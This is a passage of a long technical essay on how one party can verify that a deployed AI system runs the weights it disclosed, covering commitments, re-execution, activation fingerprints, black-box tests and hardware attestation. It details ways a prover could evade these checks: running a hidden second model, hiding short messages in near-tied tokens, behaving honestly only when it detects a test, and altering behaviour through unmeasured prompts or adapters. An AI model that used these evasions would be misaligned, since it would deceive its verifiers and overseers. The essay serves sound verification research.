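# Proving that a deployed AI runs the weights it has disclosed

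## What must be shown before disclosed weights count as the running system?

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, consists mostly of numbers learned in training, called weights. The weights and the network's architecture, the fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them, together determine which output follows from which input. The weights are stored in an ordinary file that anyone who has it can copy, send or study. But an AI agent's actions come from the whole deployed system, which consists of the weights; the prompts, memory, tools and other code around them; and the machines that run it all.

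Someone who receives a file of weights can learn a great deal about that network and still know little about the agent that sent it. Cloud customers have this problem when they pay for one model and cannot see which model answers, and so do auditors. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on public testing of AI, points out that no outsider can confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one the company released.

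The problem is hardest between rival AI systems. Suppose AI A sends AI B a file W, states that W holds its weights, and then negotiates with B from machines that B cannot see. A is the prover, the party claiming to run the disclosed weights, and B is the verifier, the party checking that claim. Even if B understood perfectly how W behaves, it would still have to establish that the messages it receives, and whatever A does after the talks, come from W.

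### Fixing the file

The easy part is ensuring that W doesn't change. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard hash function, outputs 256 bits, and changing a single weight produces a seemingly unrelated fingerprint. Different files with the same fingerprint must exist, since there are far more files than fingerprints, but generic search needs about 2^128 attempts to find a pair. So if A publishes H(W), the hash of W, before the talks begin, A cannot later pass off another file as the original.

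That makes H(W) a simple commitment, which is a published value that fixes some data so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Some commitments also hide the data until the owner chooses to reveal it. A bare hash hides W badly if B can guess what W might be, because B could hash every model available for download and look for a match. A prevents this by drawing a long random string r, publishing H(r, W) and keeping r secret. To open the commitment, A reveals r and W, and B recomputes the hash.

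None of this involves A's machines. If B asks one of them for the hash of the weights in its memory, the machine can return a stored 32-byte hash even if W has been deleted. B does somewhat better by sending a fresh random number n and asking for H(n, W), which A can compute only with access to all of W. But a correct answer shows only that A has access to a copy of W, which may be on a disk while a different network, V, writes A's letters to B.

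### What cooperation loses without the link

Game theorists have worked out what agents could gain by reading one another's code. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each player either takes 1 for itself or gives 3 to the other. If both cooperate by giving, each gets 3. If both defect by taking, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Rational players defect if they play once and cannot make binding commitments.

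Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, had the players submit computer programs, each of which can read the other's text before it chooses. One short program is enough to change the result:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two programs. When both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. The rule is brittle because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, such a program refuses to cooperate with an agent that behaves identically but whose code is formatted differently.

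Now suppose A cheats by showing B the short program but running "always defect". B's program compares its own text with the text A showed, finds them equal and cooperates. A gets 4 and B gets 0. Since A gets more this way than the 3 it would get from honest cooperation, B should expect A to cheat. If it does, it will defect too, and both will get 1 again.

Cleverer programs have the same weakness. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent's code will cooperate with it. The paper proves that no opponent can exploit DUPOC. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so if DUPOC finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate. But the proof is about the text that DUPOC received.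 If A supplies the text of a cooperator and runs a defector, B cooperates on the basis of a correct proof and still loses.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, each program receives some information about its opponent, possibly less than the opponent's full code. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for every program it might submit, every input that program might receive and every action the player might want, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that input. When both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those without randomising over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so the information about each other's programs makes no new equilibrium outcomes possible.

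In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player, A, can swap its program unseen. A never cooperates in equilibrium, because swapping in a program that defects raises A's payoff without changing B's response. B therefore defects too. A is in this position if nothing ties the disclosed file W to A's machines. Testing A on sample inputs is of limited help because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, a player watched only on test inputs can deviate unseen on all the others.

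The earlier papers build access to the true code into their models. In Tennenholtz's setting, both players give their programs to a shared computer, which compares the texts and then executes them, so the code compared is the code that runs. Critch and colleagues define each agent's source field as a valid copy of its code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, start from programs that receive their opponents' source code as input. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the theory to private facts such as military strength. They assume that disclosures cannot be false, and they write that current systems cannot achieve the transparency and commitment in their model.

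These choices are reasonable for papers about what true code would make possible. But A and B each run on their own machines, so they lack the shared computer that the papers rely on. They would need a substitute, perhaps a machine they build together while each watches the other.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) discussed a related problem in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which asks whether AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, would fight wars that leave all sides worse off. One reason for optimism was that AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies. But one of their reasons for doubt was that it may be hard to verify that the other side has disclosed its actual private information.

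When a reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake, the authors conceded that skipping this question can make the case for optimism sound too strong. They knew of plenty of work on open-source game theory, the study of agents that read each other's code, but of no paper that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had been given the other's real code. They thought AGIs might solve the practical difficulties in ways people cannot foresee, but might just as well find unforeseen ways to deceive each other. The 2026 theorem describes what happens when the evidence is missing. It does not address how A could supply that evidence, because in its model an outside designer sets what each program can observe.

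### Three claims inside "A runs W"

The sentence "A runs W" can mean several things, and A can make one of them true while another is false.

The narrowest claim is the output claim, that W produces a given output on a given input. Suppose A writes to B offering to split a disputed region evenly. The output claim is that W produces this letter when given the correspondence so far. This can be true of every letter A sends and still leave B no safer, because A can use W to write the letters and V to decide where its money and drones go. W's sincere offer then has no bearing on what A will do. More subtly, V could insert a private instruction into the text W reads. The letter would still be W's output, but on an input B has never seen.

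The stronger machine claim is that a particular machine runs W and nothing that overrides it. If this is true of the machine that both writes A's letters and gives A's orders, neither V nor any other program on that machine edits W's output, gives W secret instructions or discards W's decisions. The claim also covers the hours when B is not checking and the actions B never sees, which verified letters cannot cover, however many there are. To use the claim, B also needs a reason to think that the letters come from that machine and that A is not relaying them from elsewhere.

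A can satisfy the machine claim in full and still cheat. It can set up one machine that runs only the disclosed weights, W, and use it to negotiate, while different weights, V, run in another building and control the factories. W signs the treaty and would keep it if it could, but it has no means of doing so.

In that case, B wants proof of the sole-control claim, which is that no other system directs A's actions or resources, now or later. The claim is false if a second system is hidden somewhere, or if there is a plan to replace W a week after the signing. No inspection of a single machine can establish it, because it also covers everything else A owns and what happens in the future.

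How strong a claim B needs depends on its agreement with A. If B is buying a translation and wants to be sure that W produced it, the output claim is enough. A promise not to attack gives B little assurance without proof of sole control. Many disagreements about whether "verification works" probably arise because people have different claims in mind.

### What W leaves open

Even the output claim has no definite meaning until B knows what surrounds W. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* leaves open whether the relevant individual in dealings with an AI is the weights, one instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system made of many instances. For B's purposes, the disclosure should cover anything that can change A's behaviour. Besides W, that includes at least the following.

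- The code that reads W. The same numbers give different results under a different architecture or a coarser number format.
- Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the software adds to W when it loads. A square matrix with 8,192 rows holds about 67 million weights. A typical low-rank adapter for it (rank 16) has 262,144, or 0.4% as many, and it can retrain the network's conduct while the file W stays as it was.
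- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the network reads before every exchange.
- Memory: notes, past conversations and documents that the system retrieves and puts in front of the network.
- The sampling rule. A language model outputs probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and separate code draws from them. If that code may draw whole letters repeatedly and keep the one V likes best, then a letter that W would write once in a hundred tries turns up at least once in 300 draws with a probability of 95%.
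- Tool code. When W calls a function named "withdraw troops", what happens depends on what someone wrote inside that function.

Changes to these parts can make a system noticeably worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, complained for weeks that it had become worse, and the company traced the complaints to three changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at every turn, making Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to make answers less wordy, which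 together with other prompt changes hurt code quality.

Commenting on Anthropic's account of the problem, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the models themselves were not to blame. The changes did not affect developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, and a hash of the weights would have been the same before, during and after. Anthropic took some time to see the problem because at first neither its internal use nor its tests reproduced what users described. Anthropic was looking for an accidental fault, with full access to the system and every reason to find it, whereas B would be looking for a change that A had made on purpose and wanted to hide.

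Commitments can cover these parts as well as W. A hashes each component with its own random string, puts the hashes in a list and publishes the hash of the list. Later, A can reveal a single component, such as the tool code, by giving B the list, that component and its random string. The other components stay hidden. Memory changes with every message, so A can instead commit to the memory's starting contents and the rule for updating them. Those and the log of inputs determine the memory's contents at any later point.

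Sampling needs a random seed that neither side controls, which a commitment can also provide. A commits to a random number, B replies with its own, A opens its commitment, and the two combine the numbers into a seed that fixes every draw in the exchange. A could refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result, so B has to treat a refusal as a failed check. Once the seed, the inputs and all the components are fixed, each letter from A has, in principle, one correct text.

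## Can the verifier simply re-run the disclosed weights and compare?

B holds W, so if it also has the inputs and the seed behind one of A's letters, it can compute the correct text on its own machines. Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret can't do this. The check is called re-execution, and it doesn't require B to trust A's hardware.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Sampling code then adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. In most current software, the total for token i is

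z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the logit, g_i is a random number and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters. Two parties with the same seed add the same random amounts. B can then check a letter in four steps:

1. B assembles everything W read before writing, including the system prompt, the correspondence so far and any notes from memory.
2. B appends A's letter and runs W once over the whole text, which yields the logits at every position of the letter.
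3. B regenerates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the logits and finds the token W would pick at each position.
4. B compares these tokens with A's.

Reading a finished text takes less chip time than writing one, because the chips can process all positions at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at typically three to ten times. In this single pass, B judges each token in the context of A's earlier tokens, so one disagreement doesn't spread to the rest. If B wrote its own version of the letter from scratch, one different token near the start would change everything after it.

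### Why honest runs differ

A single mismatch does not prove that something is wrong, because computers round numbers. The number format bf16, common in AI, keeps about eight binary digits. In that format 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model outputs.

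*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software. The runs produced 80 different texts, even though sampling randomness was switched off. The lab also showed that software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of this variation, as long as the model, software and chip stay the same.

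Cloud customers can rarely insist on such software, since providers use several kinds of chip and tune their code for speed. But A and B could agree that A will run W on a specified chip and software, and B could obtain the same chip. B could then reject a letter over one wrong token. Without such an agreement, B needs a check that tolerates rounding differences but still catches cheating.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

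One such check measures how far each of A's tokens scores below the token B would have picked. B takes the total z for its own token and subtracts the total for A's. The difference is zero when the two tokens match, small when they were nearly tied, and large when W would have been very unlikely to produce A's token with that seed. B averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs it knows to be honest.

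Karvonen and colleagues tested the method, Token-DiFR, on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others contained a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or weights compressed to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly different.

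In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished the 4-bit weights from the real ones almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect) within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. On the largest model, when the comparison included honest runs from several kinds of chip, the average score did not reliably detect the wrong temperature. It also missed a simulated bug that replaced one token in a hundred with a random choice between the top two. Both became detectable when the prover and verifier used matching hardware.

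Rinberg and colleagues used the same idea against theft. They imagined an attacker who has taken over a company's server and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in ordinary replies. A separate, trusted machine re-runs a secret random selection of the replies. The thief can escape notice only by using the freedom that rounding leaves, that is, by choosing between tokens that an honest run might also have produced. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the information a thief could get out to less than 0.5%, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. (The paper gives the rate of false alarms as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its text.)

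The remaining freedom also matters to B. By the paper's simplified estimate, rounding leaves a choice of two tokens at about 2% of positions. A 1,000-token letter has about 20 such positions, so V could hide a 20-bit message to a third party in a letter that still passes the check. A message that short could carry very little of the weights, but it is long enough for a prearranged signal.

### Fingerprints from inside the network

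Comparing tokens can miss differences, since two different computations often produce the same word. Activations, the numbers inside the network, show differences much sooner. A can send a compressed record of them with each letter, and B can re-run W on the letter and compare the activations. This requires the weights and the full input, but not the seed.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least, and compresses each record to 258 bytes. The verifier counts how many of the 128 values differ from its own in the exponent of the stored number (roughly a factor of two) and rejects the record if more than 38 do. It also checks the finer digits of the values whose exponents match.

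Honest runs on different chips and with different software produced at most 28 such mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The tests had no false alarms and no misses, but the authors chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from the same experiments. They also expect small prompt changes and light retraining to be much harder to detect. This is a serious gap for B, because an adapter that changes W's behavior in one kind of situation may barely change the activations in others.

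Karvonen and colleagues have their own fingerprint, which compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed for customers who can't run the model at all. The provider passes the model's activations through a small extra network and returns the result, which is about 4 kilobytes. The customer feeds this into another small network and checks whether the output matches a label that depends on a secret. Without the secret, a provider could forge the returned numbers directly, and this attack worked 99.9% of the time.

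With the secret in place, the scheme wrongly rejected an honest provider on 3.49% of queries on average, across five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly accepted a provider using one of six smaller models on fewer than 3% of queries. All six had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so these rates are little evidence of whether the scheme would catch a lightly altered copy of W. Each secret also becomes less secure with use. After a few hundred answers under the same secret, a cheater could train a network whose forgeries passed about half the time.

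Sun and colleagues consider a third-party platform necessary to train the networks and hand out the secrets, because preparing the scheme would cost each customer too much. B could do this work itself, since it has W. But if B has the resources to run W, it has little use for the scheme, whose main advantage is that the verifier doesn't have to run W.

### Tests on the text alone

If the verifier gets only replies from the prover, with no seed or fingerprint, it can still test whether a collection of replies looks like output from W. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a collection from the service with one from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If replies agree more within each collection than between the two, the collections probably came from different models.

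With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a real substitution. The test was also run on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave replies that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

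*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The verifier generates many replies to the same prompt with the trusted model, typically 100, scores these and the service's reply by how predictable their tokens are to the trusted model, and records where the service's reply ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts are evidence of a different model.

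Both tests work less well when honest services differ from one another. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this variation by fitting one temperature to the whole batch of replies, then counting the replies that are still very unlikely under the claimed model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a dishonest service answered 10% of 200 requests with another model, the method caught it with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught it in the settings where the paper compared the methods.

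*API-TAIL* still had no power to detect substitution, even with 400 requests, when an earlier release of the same model, as served on its developer's own platform, answered 10% of ordinary requests. A could substitute a model even more closely related to W, such as W after a little more training.

Substitution is common in at least one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to provide access to well-known models. It found 17 such resellers used in 187 research papers. Of 24 model offerings examined from three of the resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the resellers' versions.

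The same team also built test services whose real models it knew. On these services, the question-based method missed 5% of substitutions, and the test by Gao and colleagues missed almost 19%. Zhang and colleagues add that passing once does not show that a service will stay consistent.

B cares more about what A does than how A writes, and *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to an agent's choice of tools. But all these tests evaluate a collection of outputs, so they can suggest that W writes most of A's letters without showing that it wrote the one containing the treaty.

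### How many outputs must B check?

Re-execution does judge outputs one by one, but B may not be able to afford it for everything A produces. Suppose a fraction f of A's outputs are false, and B re-runs k of them, chosen at random after A has committed to all of them. One check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − f. If A has produced many outputs, the checks are nearly independent, so all k miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of finding at least one false output is therefore

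1 − (1 − f)^k.

For f = 1%, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false output, and 500 checks have a 99.3% chance. The size of the collection hardly matters, so spot checks suit a cloud customer whose provider cheats on a steady share of requests. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false output when it examines one. If it does so only half the time, f effectively falls to 0.5%, and 100 checks have a 39% chance of success.

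Suppose that A sends 10,000 letters and V writes only one of them, the letter that persuades B to withdraw its troops. Then f is 0.01%, and 500 random checks have a 5% chance of including that letter. B would have to check 9,900 letters to raise the chance to 99%. B may also find the false letter too late, after the troops have gone.

Where serious harm is possible, B should check every letter before acting on it. This is probably feasible for letters, because the single pass takes little compute. It is harder to make the check work on one short text, without thousands of tokens to average over.

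The results of Rinberg and colleagues show how hard that is. On the 30-billion-parameter model, their score marked about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens as maximally suspicious, so B should expect about one such false alarm in a treaty of 1,000 tokens. If A changed "shall" to "may" in one clause, B could not tell the change from noise by this score alone. Rinberg and colleagues also check whether the token is among W's highest-ranked tokens, but "may" would probably pass that test too. An agreement to use identical chips and software would therefore help B a lot, because even a single wrong token would then count as evidence.

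### When A's inputs are secret

B can recompute a letter only if it knows everything W read. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that both fingerprints and same-seed checks need the weights, the readable context and the seed. Disclosure gives B the weights, and a jointly chosen seed is easy to arrange, but getting the context is harder.

If A is bargaining over a disputed region, its memory may include the smallest share it would accept. W needs that number to bargain well, but A would be foolish to show it to B. If A withholds it, B can't check the letter by re-running W on the same input. B also can't rule out that the withheld part contains an instruction from V telling W what to write.

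Delaying the check can help. A commits to its private context before each letter and reveals it once the terms are settled but before either side has to act on them. B then re-runs the whole correspondence and walks away if anything doesn't match. This doesn't work if the context contains secrets that stay valuable, such as the position of A's forces. Cryptographic proofs, which a later section covers, can in principle show that a letter is correct without revealing the inputs.

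Other outputs never reach B. When A orders a drone to take off, B has neither the order nor the text that led to it, so B has nothing to re-run unless someone records the traffic of A's machines.

### When A can tell that it is being tested

A prover that recognises a test can use W for the test and V for everything else. A cloud provider can do the same. A customer without access to the seed can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, and check whether the provider always picks the top token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could then run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. It could do the same for questions it recognises from well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues address this by using prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests, so the provider can't tell which requests are tests.

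An auditor of a cloud provider can disguise its questions by posing as any of the provider's thousands of customers. This defence does little for B, because A knows which messages come from B and can answer all of them with W while using V for everything else.

Tests work better if B chooses which outputs to re-run after A has committed to all of them, because A then can't run W only on the tests. Rinberg and colleagues rely on a secret random choice of this kind. But they also assume a trusted log of every input and output, which a company can keep on its own premises. B would have to rely on A's log, and A could leave out any outputs V produced.

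### When V writes and W only reads

Another weakness of fingerprints is that they don't show which model generated the text. Suppose V writes a letter. A can run W over the finished letter, record the activations and send B both the letter and the record. B then runs W over the same letter, gets the same activations and accepts, even though W didn't generate the letter.

Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than of generation. A fingerprint shows that W produces certain activations when given the text, but W can be run on any text, including text it didn't write. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could let a small model write the reply and use the large one only to make the fingerprint. The fingerprint of Sun and colleagues is even weaker evidence that W wrote the reply, because it depends on the prompt and not on the reply.

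This is a modest worry for a cloud customer, because providers that cheat usually do so to save money, and they save much less if they have to run the large model over every reply. A, however, wants to use V's decisions while keeping W's good reputation, and one extra pass through W per letter would hardly deter it.

Same-seed comparison closes most of this gap. It checks whether W, with these random numbers, would have picked each token, and a letter that V composed freely will fail almost at once. This holds only if A can't choose the seed. Otherwise A can keep redrawing the letter with new seeds and use V to choose one, and every token will still match. If both sides contribute to the seed and B can see the full input, A has little freedom left beyond the near-ties.

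A match under those conditions is strong evidence for the output claim, that W produces this letter from this input. It is no evidence of where the computation took place, since W might run only on a rented machine for a few seconds per letter. Song makes the same point about cryptographic proofs of inference, which show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation but not which chip carried it out. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *TensorCommitments* that their commitment checks "do not establish provenance".

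## How does trusted hardware attest which weights are loaded?

B needs evidence from the machine itself to support the machine claim. But A chose the software on that machine and can write software that returns any answer A wants.

Chip makers build a small security processor into the chip, with a signing key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The security processor records which software starts, then signs the record with that key. Remote attestation means using this signed record to convince someone elsewhere that particular software started. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip designed to isolate code and data even from the machine's owner.

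Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX enclaves, isolate a single program. Others isolate a confidential virtual machine, a whole operating system and its programs, from the rest of the computer. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host, the software that runs the physical computer, can't read it. Large neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's protection for GPUs works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

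### From the factory key to the signed report

Suppose A's server has an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, AMD's version of confidential virtual machines. Going by Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Each chip has its own secret from manufacture. The security processor derives a signing key from that secret and from the version numbers of its firmware, the low-level software that AMD supplies.
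2. As the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes each page of memory that the host loads into it. If D is the running hash, every page updates it to H(D, page, page details). The final value is the measurement, and changing one byte of the start-up software changes it.
3. B sends a fresh random number n.
4. Software inside the virtual machine requests a report and supplies some data of its own, including n. The security processor adds the measurement and the machine's settings and signs everything.
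5. B checks the signature against a certificate that AMD issues for this chip's key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key vouches for the intermediate one. B must already have a genuine copy of the root key.
6. B compares the measurement with the value it expects.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a verifier can compute the expected value independently if the software is public and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same bytes. If the software is secret, the verifier learns only that something with a certain hash is running. A has already disclosed W, so it has little reason to hide the program that serves W, and B should insist on seeing the source code.

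In TDX, Intel's system for confidential virtual machines, the processor produces an unsigned report, and a separate enclave confirms that the report came from the same computer before signing it. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the owner must also register the machine with Intel at its first start and again after adding or swapping a processor. The data a verifier needs, such as lists of revoked certificates, expires after 30 days, so Intel stays involved long after it has sold the chip.

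*RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation from the internet standards body IETF, notes that signing the random number n shows only that the chip signed after B chose n. The values in the report may be much older. AMD's chip takes its measurement when the virtual machine starts, which could be months before it signs the report.

### A separate report for the GPU

W's arithmetic happens mostly on the GPU, so B needs evidence about that chip too. NVIDIA publishes few details about how the GPU provides this evidence, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100 by modifying the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers and intercepting traffic between the software and the chip.

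NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key for signing reports, which the identity key certifies. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine then collects a chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case the driver has supplied a false one, and uses an online NVIDIA service to check that every certificate is still valid. After these checks, it fetches the GPU's report, which has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and compares them with values from another NVIDIA service.

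The GPU's report would look the same whether the GPU was running W or V, because it records the device's state and not the models that users load. B also has to know that the processor's report and the GPU's report come from the same machine, or A could pair a processor in one building with a GPU in another. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes one way to link the reports, in which the processor's report includes the random number from the GPU's report alongside the fingerprint of the certificate that the virtual machine uses for encrypted connections.

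### Getting the weights into the report

The processor's report usually omits the weights too. It covers what the host loads at launch, such as the operating system's kernel, but software typically reads the weights from disk later. The company Confidential AI encountered this problem with its own product. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* reports that two different workloads on the same machine have the same attestation, because both start after the measurement.

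One remedy is to hash the weights when they are loaded. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory rules, hashes the weights once per run and ties the hash to attestations of both the processor and the GPU. In A's case, the measured program would read W, hash it and include H(W) in the data that the chip signs.

The chip signs whatever hash the software supplies without checking it, so A could write a program that loads V and supplies H(W). B has to read the serving program and confirm that it hashes the same bytes it then uses. If the program hashes the file and then reads it again from A's disk, A can swap the file between the two reads. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU itself, which is faster than hashing on the CPU and happens closer to where the weights end up.

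Checking the disk block by block solves the problem of the swapped file. The builder of the disk image cuts it into small blocks, hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. Whenever the kernel reads a block, it checks the block against this tree of hashes. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, 60 gigabytes of weights make about 15 million blocks, but the root hash is only 32 bytes, so it fits in the kernel's start-up command. In Edgeless Systems' software, the launch measurement covers that command. If A changes a weight, even a week after launch, reading it causes an error.

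Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can also hash whole files as programs open them. Imamura describes how it logs each file's name and hash, then uses the entry to update a register that software can add to but not return to an earlier value. B would get a list of the files covered by the logging rules and could check it for unexpected ones.

### Releasing keys only to a measured program

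The third method uses encrypted weights. A service called a key broker holds the decryption key and releases it only after the requesting machine has attested that it runs an approved program. Model companies want this when they install valuable weights on a customer's computers.

A current example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving software. Both the model's builder and the custodian of the weights' decryption key sign its policy. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The serving program asks the key broker for a single-use challenge. It returns evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the policy requires it, that ties together the challenge,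 the program's measurement and a temporary public key. If the certificates, signatures and dates are valid, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. If the program doesn't renew its permission on schedule, it must stop serving and wipe the decryption key.

OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests use invented certificate roots and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, tried the demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed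 one, but this tested only the release rules, since no trusted hardware was involved. Siddique also warns that software with an approved measurement may still be unsafe, since it could include a function for exporting weights.

Key release solves a different problem from B's. It keeps weights away from the owner of the machine, whereas A already has W and V in readable form and needs nobody's key to run either. But B can borrow the idea. If the serving program creates a signing key inside the protected memory and never lets it out, B can ignore any letter without that key's signature. (Keys can also limit what an agent is able to do, a use that belongs with the problem of hidden second systems.)

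### What B checks before it accepts

Suppose A and B agree on a serving program, P, whose source code both have read. P loads the weights, W, hashes them, creates a signing key and signs each letter. A runs P in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with one NVIDIA GPU.

P can put 64 bytes of its own data into the processor's report, according to Debian's *abi.go*, source code for reading such reports. P uses this space for two SHA-256 hashes: H(W), and a hash of n, P's public signing key and the GPU's report. B then checks the fields.

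| Field | What B requires | What A could do if B skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | An unbroken, unrevoked chain to the AMD root key B already holds | Sign a report with a key A made up |
| Firmware versions | Versions with no known flaws | Run old firmware and exploit a published flaw |
| Debug setting | Off | Read and alter P's memory from the host |
| Measurement (48 bytes) | The value B got by building P and its operating system from source | Run a program that loads V and supplies H(W) |
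| Host data (32 bytes) | The agreed configuration hash | Start P under different rules |
| Report data, first half | H(W), matching the disclosed file | Load different weights |
| Report data, second half | The hash of B's n, P's public key and the GPU's report | Replay an old report, or sign letters on another machine |
| GPU report | A valid chain to NVIDIA, a number derived from n, expected firmware hashes, protection switched on | Use a GPU whose memory the host can change |

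The measurement is the most important row because P supplies the report data itself. If B has the wrong program, a correct H(W) doesn't show that W is loaded.

Checking all this requires software that supports the hardware in use. *EnclaveX*, a 2026 system for attesting AI programs on processors and GPUs, relied on an existing verification service that could not fully check the measurements from NVIDIA's H200, a newer GPU than the H100. *EnclaveX* also found that attesting the individual program added only about 1% to the time needed to attest the processor and GPU.

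### The prompt that nobody measured

Suppose that P reads its system prompt from a text file on an ordinary disk, and A writes in the file: "Offer an even split, but word the withdrawal clause so that it lapses after thirty days." The measurement and H(W) are still correct, because neither P nor W has changed, so B accepts the report. W then runs on the machine A described and writes a treaty designed to cheat B.

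An adapter can go undetected in the same way. If P can load adapters on request and hashes only the main weight file, A can add an adapter that changes W's behavior on troop withdrawals without changing any field in the table.

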